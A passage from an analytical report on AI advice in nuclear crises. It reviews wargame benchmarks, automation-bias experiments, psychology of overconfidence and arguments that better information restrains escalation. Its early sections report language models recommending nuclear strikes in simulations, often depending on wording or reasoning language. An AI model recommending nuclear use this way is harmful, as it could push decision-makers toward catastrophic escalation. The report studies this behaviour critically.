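The benchmark also tested whether models respond differently to the prospect of strategic and tactical nuclear strikes, a distinction that limited nuclear war depends on. One version of each escalation prompt told the model that the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Another gave the same warning but mentioned a tactical strike, and a baseline version added neither sentence. Compared with the baseline, the strategic wording significantly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The tactical wording significantly raised it only for DeepSeek, by 5.4 points.

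When the researchers compared the two wordings directly, only DeepSeek and ERNIE gave significantly different answers, so there is little evidence that most of the models distinguished between tactical and strategic strikes. Payne's models seemed to distinguish between them much more sharply, since they used tactical weapons readily and rarely attacked cities. The benchmark could have missed such a distinction because its menu did not offer a choice between the two kinds of strike. The models also were not asked whether a tactical strike would stay limited, which is what a leader would most want to know.

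The fixed menu of answers is another limitation. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. They usually proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. The team set no correct answers because even experts can disagree sharply about what a state should do.

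### The same question in Japanese

Small changes in wording can have much larger effects than those in the benchmark. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Rian Touchent, a researcher in Paris, asked nine models to advise an imaginary country on the last move of a strategy game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and a nuclear attack would win the game at once with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent gave the models prompts with the same meaning in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and ran each version 30 times.

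When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear attack in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, the rate was 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also became more restrained in Japanese when its side was far ahead. Five other models attacked in most runs in every language.

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. In the easy-win scenario, Claude Sonnet attacked in 93% of runs when an English prompt told it to write its analysis in English, and in 37% when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Even the instruction to reason in English had a large effect, since the rate without it was 40%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. This is plausible, and the model's Japanese reasoning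 often mentioned moral consequences, but no one outside Anthropic can inspect Claude's training data.

This experiment shows that an instruction most officials would regard as a formality can more than double the rate at which a model recommends a nuclear attack. It provides no evidence about whether a nuclear war can stay limited, because the opponent had no way to strike back.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its results show how much the choice of test matters.

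| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, without a deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for up to 12 to 20 turns | Every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Make the last move against an opponent that could not retaliate | Every run |

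The rows are not strictly comparable, since a game with more turns gives more chances to use a nuclear weapon. But an analyst who wanted to present GPT-5.2 as cautious or as reckless could find a published test to support either view. An analyst with no such aim could still get a misleading answer by setting or omitting a deadline without realising how much it mattered.

Better models may give more consistent answers, and developers can train them to do so. Checking whether the answers are right is much harder. Jensen and colleagues suggest asking human experts the same questions, which would at least show where the models differ from them, though no expert has experienced a nuclear exchange.

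## How people use machine advice, and whether confidence changes decisions

A model's prediction that a nuclear strike will stay limited matters only if someone believes it and acts on it. Researchers have tested how readily people follow bad advice from a machine, mostly in tasks much simpler than predicting how a government will react to a nuclear explosion. Their results give some reason to worry that officials will trust AI too much. But players in wargames about AI advisers have often been suspicious of the machine, and even a leader who trusts it completely may make the same decision they would have made without it.

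### Experiments on automation bias

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on AI advice in a military setting. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each plane. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

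Other things being equal, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. If officials follow the same pattern, those who use a chatbot every day but have never studied how it works may be the most easily swayed. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, though, because the advice was sometimes right.

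Participants who had identified every plane correctly in five practice rounds changed their answers less often than those who had got them all wrong. Participants learned from the practice rounds how good their own judgement was. A president has no such practice at predicting how an enemy will respond to a nuclear strike.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the civilians 9.0%. The researchers' statistical model put the rates at about 8% and 18% when only rounds in which the AI was wrong were counted. The cadets were also better at identifying planes, but the difference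 in switching remained after the researchers allowed for that.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44%, or roughly 520. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it was counted as rejecting correct advice.

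Ignoring a machine can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew disregarded correct information from its combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to the young civilians. The cadets' attention to testing would be useful in a nuclear crisis, because no one could truthfully say that a system forecasting nuclear escalation had been tested on real nuclear exchanges. But an official might hear that the system had passed extensive tests and not ask whether they tested its ability to find missile launchers or to predict what governments do.

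These results apply only partly to nuclear decisions. The cadets were volunteers from a single course, decades younger than the people who advise presidents, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. More importantly, participants in the easier rounds could check the AI's answer against a picture guide. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds because one of the plane's identifying features was hidden, so participants could not check the answer. A forecast of an enemy's reply is much more like a harder round.

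In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 participants read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they had less than two minutes to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. In the last crisis, the warning data looked fairly harmless, but a supposed AI system put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. Among participants who had seen the AI do well in the first four crises, 31% launched, compared with 9% of those who had no AI and 9% of those who had seen the AI fail badly once.

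The effect was large, but the groups were small. The percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people with the reliable AI and 3 of 34 without it. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and none received the same warning from a human adviser, so people might have followed a confident general just as readily. Still, one visible failure was enough to remove the effect. A system that forecasts nuclear escalation will probably never fail visibly in peacetime, since no nuclear exchange will prove it wrong. Its users would learn the same lesson only if trainers staged a failure.

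### More information and more confidence

More information can make people overconfident even when they aren't deferring to a machine. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists, a patient's case history in four parts. After each part they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient and estimated how likely they were to be right. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have given 20%.

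Paul Slovic found much the same with eight experienced horse-racing handicappers. They chose the facts they considered most useful from a list of 88 about each horse and then predicted the results of past races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 of them. On average they did no better with 40 facts than with 5, but they became steadily more confident.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the Central Intelligence Agency, used both experiments to warn analysts about collecting ever more detail. He thought experienced analysts usually base their judgement on a few important facts, and that further detail about the same factors mostly makes them more confident in it. He made an exception for information that changes an analyst's idea of which factors matter.

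AI sensing tools will often supply the kind of detail Heuer warned about. Suppose an analyst thinks that an enemy leader will accept a ceasefire after a small nuclear strike because the enemy's army is collapsing. If software finds another 200 abandoned tanks, the analyst knows more about the collapse but has little reason to be more certain of the ceasefire. An intercepted message in which the leader tells a general that surrender would mean his own execution would be far more useful, because it might change the analyst's mind about what the leader wants.

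Heuer was drawing an analogy, since neither experiment involved intelligence analysts. The handicappers worked alone, whereas a president hears from several advisers, who may catch one another's mistakes. But the handicappers became overconfident even though they see race results every week, and nuclear planners cannot get that kind of feedback.

### The illusion of control

In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer had office workers buy one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although choosing a ticket had not improved anyone's chances. Langer called this the illusion of control and argued that people treat chance as skill when a situation has some features of skill, such as choice, practice or competition.

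A planning tool would let officers adjust a strike in many ways. They could lower the yield of a weapon, move the target away from a town, run the simulation again and see the predicted risk of escalation fall from 30% to 12%. After an afternoon of this, they might well feel they had made the strike safer. Some of the changes might really do so, since the choice of target seemed to matter a great deal in Cancian and colleagues' wargames. But the officers would feel more in control even if the fall came entirely from the model's assumptions about the enemy.

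The lottery is an imperfect comparison because a government has some real influence over how an opponent responds. People may also have asked more for a ticket they had chosen because they would regret selling a winner, not because they thought it more likely to win. Langer's experiment gives a reason to test whether planning software creates an illusion of control, but does not show that it does. If, as Pelopidas argues, leaders have mistaken luck in past crises for control, they may have a version of the illusion before they use any software.

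### Johnson's three effects

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argued in 2026 that AI-generated scenarios could distort nuclear decisions in three ways, one of which is by making extreme outcomes seem normal. If a model keeps producing wars in which China responds to American naval movements with nuclear weapons, planners may start to treat that response as likely and prepare for it, even if it is very improbable.

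Second, leaders may wrongly infer hostile intent. Johnson's example is Iran's 2025 retaliation against an American base in Qatar, which Iran designed to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but he suggests a model might have classified the attack simply as aggression.

Finally, simulations may change the behaviour they are supposed to predict. Johnson illustrates this with a fictional crisis in 2028. An American system estimates an 82% chance that China will attack Guam or Okinawa with missiles within 96 hours. American commanders disperse their aircraft as a precaution. A Chinese system then puts the chance of an American strike at 91%, so China readies its missiles. The American system detects this and raises its estimate to 95%.

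The last step, raising the estimate from 82% to 95%, is a mistake. An 82% chance means odds of about 4.6 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. The increase would make sense only if China were about four times as likely to ready its missiles when planning an attack as when not planning one. But in the story China was reacting to the American alert and would have readied its missiles either way, so the American estimate should have stayed close to 82%.

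Johnson supports his argument with research on human bias and on earlier intelligence failures, but he did not test whether AI scenarios have these effects on anyone. His fictional crises, which he wrote with help from language models including ChatGPT, show clearly how such a crisis could unfold, but they are not evidence that one would.

Johnson's three effects bear on escalation control in different ways. Repetition would raise a leader's confidence in control only if most of the simulated wars stayed limited, as they did in Keay's work. A leader who watches one simulated limited strike after another end in general nuclear war should become less confident. Mistaken inferences and feedback between the two sides are dangerous even if neither leader believes in limited nuclear war, because a leader who expects an attack may strike first out of fear. Johnson accepts that AI could also encourage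 restraint if governments design and use it well.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, also worry that leaders will mistake a fluent recommendation for the product of careful and even ethical deliberation, and will then shift some of the responsibility for going to war onto the system. Leaders could not tell from the style of such a recommendation how little evidence supported it.

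### Players who doubted the machine

People playing national leaders in games about AI have often been much more sceptical than these arguments suggest. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a Carnegie Endowment exercise in which technology and regional experts discussed a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them an imaginary AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room, and all of this slowed them down.

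But one of the same experts compared having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there, and Chivvis and Kavanagh think that junior analysts might hesitate to challenge a system with that kind of reputation. They add that the Pentagon can afford to build better AI than the State Department. A president might therefore get advice mostly from a model that reflects the military's view of a crisis.

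In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe an exercise they ran for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation in California. Players acted as national security advisers during a crisis among four invented countries. The players discounted information from AI tools and had more confidence in human sources, though the researchers did not measure how much more.

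Most of them had few objections to CasX, an imaginary program for reducing casualties, but DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation, was much more controversial. If real officials reacted like this, they would be most suspicious of escalation forecasts, which deserve the most suspicion. But the casualty program might still mislead them. Schlesinger's low casualty estimates made limited nuclear war look more manageable, even though they did not cover escalation.

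AI researchers took part in the exercise and asked many of the hard technical questions. Wehsener and colleagues think that a group of policymakers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. The policymakers distrusted systems they found hard to understand, whether or not those systems were realistic. That kind of distrust could fade as people get used to AI.

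Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has studied the problem for several years. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024) describes a crisis over Taiwan in which people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article for Vox, the journalist Joshua Keating (2026) recounts playing a Hoover game in autumn 2025 about a similar crisis. His team played senior Chinese officials who could let an AI system run their ships' defences. Although the system had been 95% accurate in tests, every group required a human to approve each shot, however bad the crisis became. This shows that people are reluctant to let a machine fire on its own, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would believe the same machine's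 forecast.

Schneider worries that some commanders want AI to do more. In remarks to Politico quoted by Futurism, she described senior officers who hope for a system that will study wargame results and, in a crisis, "tell me what the solution is based on what the AI interpretation is". Keating also reports that the top American general in South Korea told reporters he regularly consulted ChatGPT to help with command decisions.

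An AI adviser would not necessarily push a president towards war either. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* describes a Taiwan game in which a human team consistently escalated, while an AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The models in Payne's games behaved in almost the opposite way.

Players in all these exercises knew that AI was one of the organisers' topics, which probably made them more suspicious than usual. Real officials would more likely get an AI forecast as one line in a long briefing, from a system they had used for years. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for experimental wargames on AI decision support in nuclear crises. In such a game, researchers could give some teams a forecast from an AI and others the same forecast from a human, and compare what the teams do.

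### When more confidence reverses a decision

By the arithmetic given earlier, a leader who thinks a failed limited strike would cost nine times what a successful one would gain needs to be more than 90% confident that it will stay limited. Suppose success is worth 1 unit and failure costs 9. (The numbers are invented.) At 60% confidence, the expected result is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3,

so the leader does not strike. A planning tool then raises the leader's confidence to 92%, and the expected result becomes

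0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.2.

The leader now strikes. If the true chance is still 60%, the leader has accepted an expected loss of 3 units because of the tool.

A rise from 60% to 92% increases the odds from 1.5:1 to 11.5:1. To justify that rise, the tool's output would have to be almost eight times as likely if the strike would stay limited as if it would not. A simulation that tends to predict limited wars either way could justify only a small fraction of it.

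Even a large increase in confidence may not change a leader's decision. In this example, a leader whose confidence rises from 20% to 85% still does not strike. However, a leader who expects to be overthrown and killed after a conventional defeat may see much more to gain from a strike. If failure is only twice as bad as success is good, the confidence needed to strike falls to 67%, and a tool that raises confidence from 60% to 70% would change the decision. Believing that limited strikes are controllable could also prevent a war by making the threat to use them more credible, but this possible benefit does not help a leader decide whether to carry out the threat.

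### Do people choose this way?

In "Atomic Aversion" (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how the chance of success affects public support for a nuclear strike. They asked a sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria, and that the president could destroy the site with either nuclear or conventional weapons. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 45%, about half did.

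A stated probability can therefore change what many people want their government to do with nuclear weapons. But al-Qaeda could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the probability was only the chance of destroying a building. Participants did not have to judge whether a nuclear war would stay limited. Officials might also be more cautious than participants, who had no responsibility for the result.

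Reid Pauly's "Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?" (2018) examines declassified records of wargames that American officials, some of cabinet rank, played between 1958 and 1972. The players were generally very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They worried about escalation, America's reputation, the precedent they would set and whether the weapons would be militarily useful. A forecast that escalation was unlikely would have addressed only the first of these worries. Players in more recent games by Cancian and colleagues used nuclear weapons more readily, but the designers had asked them to think mainly about military value.

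Schneider and two colleagues provide perhaps the most relevant evidence in "Hacking Nuclear Stability" (2023). They had 580 players respond to an invented crisis. Some teams had a secret cyberattack they could use against the opponent's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system might be vulnerable. Fear of being vulnerable did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. Confidence in a cyberattack was more dangerous, because it encouraged teams to attack the opponent's nuclear forces more aggressively. Greater confidence in a tool did change what players did in this game, though mainly in the attacks they made before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

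Together, these studies make it plausible that greater confidence would lead some leaders to take more nuclear risks. But none of them tested whether raising a leader's confidence that a nuclear war would stay limited makes the leader more willing to start one. An experiment that did would be fairly easy to run with officers or former officials, and would test the fifth premise much more directly.

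### An escalation risk of 14.2%

*AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, opens with a fictional president consulting an AI adviser called Prometheus. Prometheus recommends exploding a tactical nuclear weapon under the sea as a demonstration, and forecasts a "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness", a 14.2% risk of escalation and no civilian deaths. The intelligence director defends the forecast by saying that Prometheus predicts an adversary's responses in more detail than any human team.

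The decimal places suggest far more knowledge than anyone could have. Measuring a risk of about 14% to the nearest tenth of a percentage point would require results from nearly two million real, comparable nuclear strikes. Prometheus's output also lacks a definition of escalation, so the president cannot tell whether 14.2% is the chance of one more explosion at sea or of losing every major American city.

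Removing numerical probabilities from machine advice would not necessarily help. In 1961 American military planners told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success, though they privately put the odds at about three to one against. In a 2017 study by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering information, than those who read vague words. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident.

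A less misleading screen could keep the numbers but show where they came from and how much they might change. The ranges below are invented.

| Prometheus's forecast | What an honest screen might show |
|---|---|
| Civilian loss: zero | No deaths expected from the explosion itself if the weapon works as planned. Deaths from retaliation are not included. |
| Deterrence effectiveness: 73.7% | 30% to 85%, depending on the model used and its assumptions about the enemy leader. No past cases. |
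| Escalation risk: 14.2% | 5% to 60% for general nuclear war within a month, and highest if the enemy leader expects to lose power. No past cases. |

The screen could also show when the recommendation would change. For the leader who thinks failure would be nine times as bad as success would be good, the strike is worthwhile only if the risk of general war is below 10%. Most of the range from 5% to 60% is above that. The staff could then focus on judging whether the enemy leader expects to lose power, which matters much more than whether the risk is 14.2% or 14.3%.

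Experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, published in 2020, found that giving members of the public a numerical range reduced their trust in a figure only slightly. This weakens an objection officials might raise, that a president will ignore a system that reports so much uncertainty. A greater danger is that a president who already wants to strike will remember the 5% and forget the 60%. Advisers can at least point to the 60% if the screen shows the full range, but if it shows only 14.2%, they may not know that the estimate could be that high.

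## The argument that better information restrains escalation

A more honest forecast than the one Prometheus gave might stop a president from ordering a nuclear strike. Some supporters of military AI go further and argue that better information makes governments less likely to escalate. Wars often begin because governments misjudge each other, so better information should prevent some of them. Better warning should filter out false alarms and give leaders time to think. Simulations should show which plans are dangerous, and perhaps reveal ways out of a crisis, before anyone has to act.

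### Why governments that misjudge each other fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states go to war when both sides lose something by fighting and would do better to agree beforehand on the outcome that the war would have produced.

Suppose A and B are disputing territory worth 100 units. Both think A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and war would cause each of them losses worth 10 units. A then expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both.

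Now suppose B has secretly bought new missiles and thinks A's chance is only 30%. A still wants at least 50, but B will give up no more than 40, so they have no deal. More generally, write *p*_A for A's estimate of its own chance of winning, *p*_B for B's estimate of A's chance, and *c*_A and *c*_B for the costs of war as shares of the territory's value. A peaceful deal exists only if

*p*_A − *p*_B ≤ *c*_A + *c*_B.

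Here the disagreement is 0.3, which is more than the combined costs of 0.2. If A learned about the missiles and both sides settled on 45%, the disagreement would disappear and they could make a deal.

Fearon adds that governments often have good reasons to hide such information. They may exaggerate their strength to get better terms, or conceal it to keep the advantage of surprise. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly have corrected the Russians without giving away its plans. Sensors might help by revealing facts that diplomats have reason to conceal.

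### Spy satellites and serious disputes

The best statistical evidence for this view comes from *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke 2021), a study of pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Military disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did.

An article for the Lowy Institute explains why satellites might help restrain escalation even though an attacker can use them too. A traditional spy who finds a weak point has to keep it secret, or the enemy will repair it. That makes it tempting to exploit the weakness in an attack. Everyone knows about satellites, and hiding from them is hard, so an attacker expects to lose the advantage of surprise. The defender then has less reason to strike first out of fear. If satellites make one side obviously stronger,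 the weaker side will usually make concessions instead of fighting.

Early and Gartzke found that the result held after they accounted for power, distance, alliances and rivalries. But their study was observational, so something other than satellites could explain the result. The United States, the Soviet Union and China were among the first countries to have satellites and also had nuclear weapons, which gave other countries a separate reason to avoid a major war with them.

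In early 2022 the same two scholars applied their argument to the Russian forces gathering around Ukraine. They wrote for Good Authority that the lack of surprise could give Vladimir Putin pause, but that satellites could show what Russia was doing, not why. Russia invaded that February. The 2026 war with Iran also began despite commercial tracking of American forces. MizarVision, a Chinese company, followed them by combining satellite images with aircraft-tracking data, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. An analyst quoted in bne IntelliNews' *China's high quality commercial satellite images upend the space-based intelligence balance* said that no one could now secretly mass 200 aircraft, because AI models label the planes in commercial images.

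Two wars do not refute an average effect over 60 years, but they do suggest that visibility does little to stop an attacker who expects to win without surprise. None of the disputes in the study involved a nuclear exchange, so the study is much stronger evidence that information prevents serious wars than that it would keep a nuclear war limited.

### Facts about forces and facts about resolve

Fearon also shows that two governments can agree completely about the military balance and still go to war, because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer.

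Suppose A and B are in a dispute over a prize worth 100 units. Both know that A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and that war would cost A 10. A does not know whether war would cost B 5 or 30, and thinks the two equally likely. B will give up at most 65 units to avoid war if its cost is 5, and at most 90 if its cost is 30. A can safely demand 65. If A demands 90 instead, it has a half chance of getting 90 and a half chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 70. Because 70 is more than 65, A demands 90 and accepts an even chance of war.

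A better satellite would not prevent the war, because each side already judges the other's forces correctly. A tool that correctly identified how willing B is to fight would prevent it, but one that mistook a determined B for a less determined one would make A even more confident in demanding too much.

Governments try to tell each other how determined they are, but they often aren't believed. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warning had little effect on them. They knew what Russia had said but had no way to tell whether it was true.

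This is an even greater problem when nuclear weapons are involved. The left-hand side of the inequality above can never be more than 1, so no disagreement about who would win can rule out a deal if the combined costs of war are greater than the value of the territory, as they almost certainly would be in a general nuclear war. Two leaders who both fear such a war are therefore unlikely to fight just because they disagree about the military balance. They are more likely to fight because each expects the other to back down first, and AI tracking of missiles and submarines gives them little information about whether the other will.

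Supporters can reply that software might also find evidence of resolve, such as intercepted orders or preparations that a bluffing government would not make. Such evidence would be very valuable, but Fearon points out that the most convincing signals, such as mobilising troops, are convincing partly because they create a real risk of war. AI might help a government notice such a signal sooner, but the sender would already have made the crisis more dangerous.

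### The India–Pakistan crisis of 2025

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan tested what satellite analysis can contribute. A terrorist attack on 22 April led to Indian strikes on 7 May and four days of fighting. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* calls this the most serious military crisis between the two countries in decades.

Indian companies helped analyse satellite images and other tracking data. *The New Normal*, an article in the magazine *Open*, reports that the companies provided proof of Indian strikes in Pakistan, and that analysts thought its quick release made India's management of escalation more credible. This may have helped to limit the fighting, since a government that can show voters it hit its targets has less need to strike again. But this episode is weak evidence about AI, because Kris Nair, the founder of one of the companies, said that the very high-resolution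 images confirming the damage needed no special programs or tools.

Those images showed what India had already hit, but Pakistan could not tell from them whether the next missile carried a nuclear warhead. The images also could not settle the political dispute behind the fighting. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) found that Indian and Pakistani officials and experts disagreed about how the crisis began, escalated and ended. India blamed Pakistan for the April attack, while Pakistan called it a false flag operation that India used as a pretext.

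AI also made the information worse. SIPRI, quoted in The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash*, warned that AI-generated disinformation could easily have led to an extended conflict and possibly a direct nuclear confrontation. Mainstream media in both India and Pakistan broadcast false stories of victories and captured territory. India's army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, has said that India's main military contact in Pakistan never raised a nuclear threat, so the danger may have been smaller than SIPRI feared.

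The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) thinks that Indian and Pakistani leaders have contained escalation rather well in their recent crises, but that this has not made them less willing to take risks. If better information helped them avoid disaster in 2025, it might also encourage them to think they can manage the next crisis.

### Losing a drone instead of a crew

Supporters also point to research on drones, which provide much of the information that AI systems analyse. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) split 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them 30 minutes to plan the American response after an imaginary country shot down a reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three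 of the other teams did.

Seven teams is a very small sample. If aircraft type made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed-aircraft group is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

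The experiment does not show that information restrains escalation, because both groups had the same information. The teams that lost a drone were calmer because no one had died, and one player joked about sending the other country a bill. Still, the result supports the related argument that AI-guided drones can make collecting information less dangerous.

Drones may also cause more incidents. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that they make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. The total risk depends on both effects. Ten incidents with a 2% chance of escalating give about an 18% chance that at least one escalates. If drones halve the chance for each incident but triple the number of incidents, the total rises to about 26%. (These numbers are invented, and they assume the incidents are independent.)

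### Warning time and false alarms

The case for AI in early warning is more direct. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that software could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate by recognising patterns faster than people can. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification experiment with Lauren Kahn, makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A leader with a few more minutes can think more carefully and may be less likely to strike first in response to a false warning.

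The main difficulty is that a more sensitive warning system is less likely to miss an attack but raises more false alarms, so officials may learn to ignore it. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, described this problem in a 1978 article, "Analysis, War, and Decision".

Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and wrongly raises the alarm for 0.1% of harmless events. Its operators make it more sensitive, so that it now detects 99.9% of attacks but raises the alarm for 1% of harmless events. Over 1,000 harmless events, the number of false alarms rises from about one to ten. During a crisis, an official thinks there is a 1% chance that an unexplained flash is an attack. An alarm from the original system should raise that to

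(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

An alarm from the more sensitive system should raise it to only about 50%. An official who did not know about the change might still treat it as 91%.

Better software can avoid this trade-off by reducing both kinds of error at once. It might compare a flash seen by a satellite with radar data, or recognise sunlight reflected from clouds. If a new system detected 99.9% of attacks and raised the alarm for only 0.01% of harmless events, an alarm would justify about 99% confidence that an attack was under way. Betts's objection therefore applies to making a system more sensitive, not to every improvement in warning.

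The remaining problem is whether anyone can measure the software's error rate in a nuclear crisis. Messmer notes that peacetime data may be a poor guide. During a crisis, governments move their missiles, jam radars and fly unusual missions. Software that made one mistake per 10,000 events in peacetime might make mistakes much more often in those conditions.

Limited nuclear options also make accurate warning more important, because they weaken one of the simplest ways to recognize a false alarm, which is the size of the reported attack. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the report partly because he knew the system was new and partly because he thought a real American attack would involve many more missiles. If the United States had been known to favor strikes with a handful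 of missiles, the small number would have been a much weaker reason for doubt.

People also have to trust a good system for it to help. Officials who still distrusted warning software because of its early failures might ignore it when it correctly identified an alarm as false.

### Seeing the crisis from the other side

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who study trust and diplomacy, hope AI can help leaders understand their opponents. According to Zatsepina's summary in *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026), they propose that AI could explore a wider range of scenarios and help each side recognise the other's motives and red lines. For example, a president might see a Russian missile deployment as preparation for an attack. A model's description of the same events from Moscow's side might raise the possibility that Russia feared losing its missiles, which would give the president a reason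 to offer reassurance instead of a threat.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to estimate how an enemy would respond to American options. He gives an invented forecast of China's response if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons:

| Chinese response | Chance |
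|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| A nuclear strike on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

A planner who had never considered a nuclear response might choose another target after seeing a 12% chance of one, which is the kind of restraint Peters has in mind. But a planner who had feared a 30% chance would find the same forecast reassuring. Peters says commanders should treat the model as only one input, and that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict an adversary's responses better than people can. Whether it can is hard to test. If the United States bombed the base and China did nothing, that outcome would be consistent with a forecast of 5% or 90% as well as 12%.

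Zatsepina doubts that the stabilising uses of AI will work in practice, because they depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rival governments seldom have. She adds that states understand deterrence differently, and describes Russia as more coercive than the West in its approach and more willing to escalate early, so a model built on American assumptions could misread a Russian signal.

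This is a strong objection to shared crisis software, but it is less convincing against a tool that one government uses on its own. An American official can ask a model how a deployment looks to Moscow without needing Moscow's trust. The official also doesn't need to believe the model's answer if it leads to something analysts can check. Suppose that in a simulation, China treats an attack on a certain radar as preparation for a nuclear strike. Analysts could then look for evidence that the radar serves China's nuclear forces. If it does, planners can remove it from the target list, whether or not the model's probabilities are accurate.

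Using a model to suggest neglected dangers is much easier to defend than using it to certify that a strike is safe. A planner can investigate a danger the model suggests, but a model that finds no danger may have missed one.

### The same facts can tempt one side and frighten the other

Cold War satellites both reassured and tempted American officials. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that satellites ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War. In 1961 they helped show that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles, which relieved American fears of falling behind.

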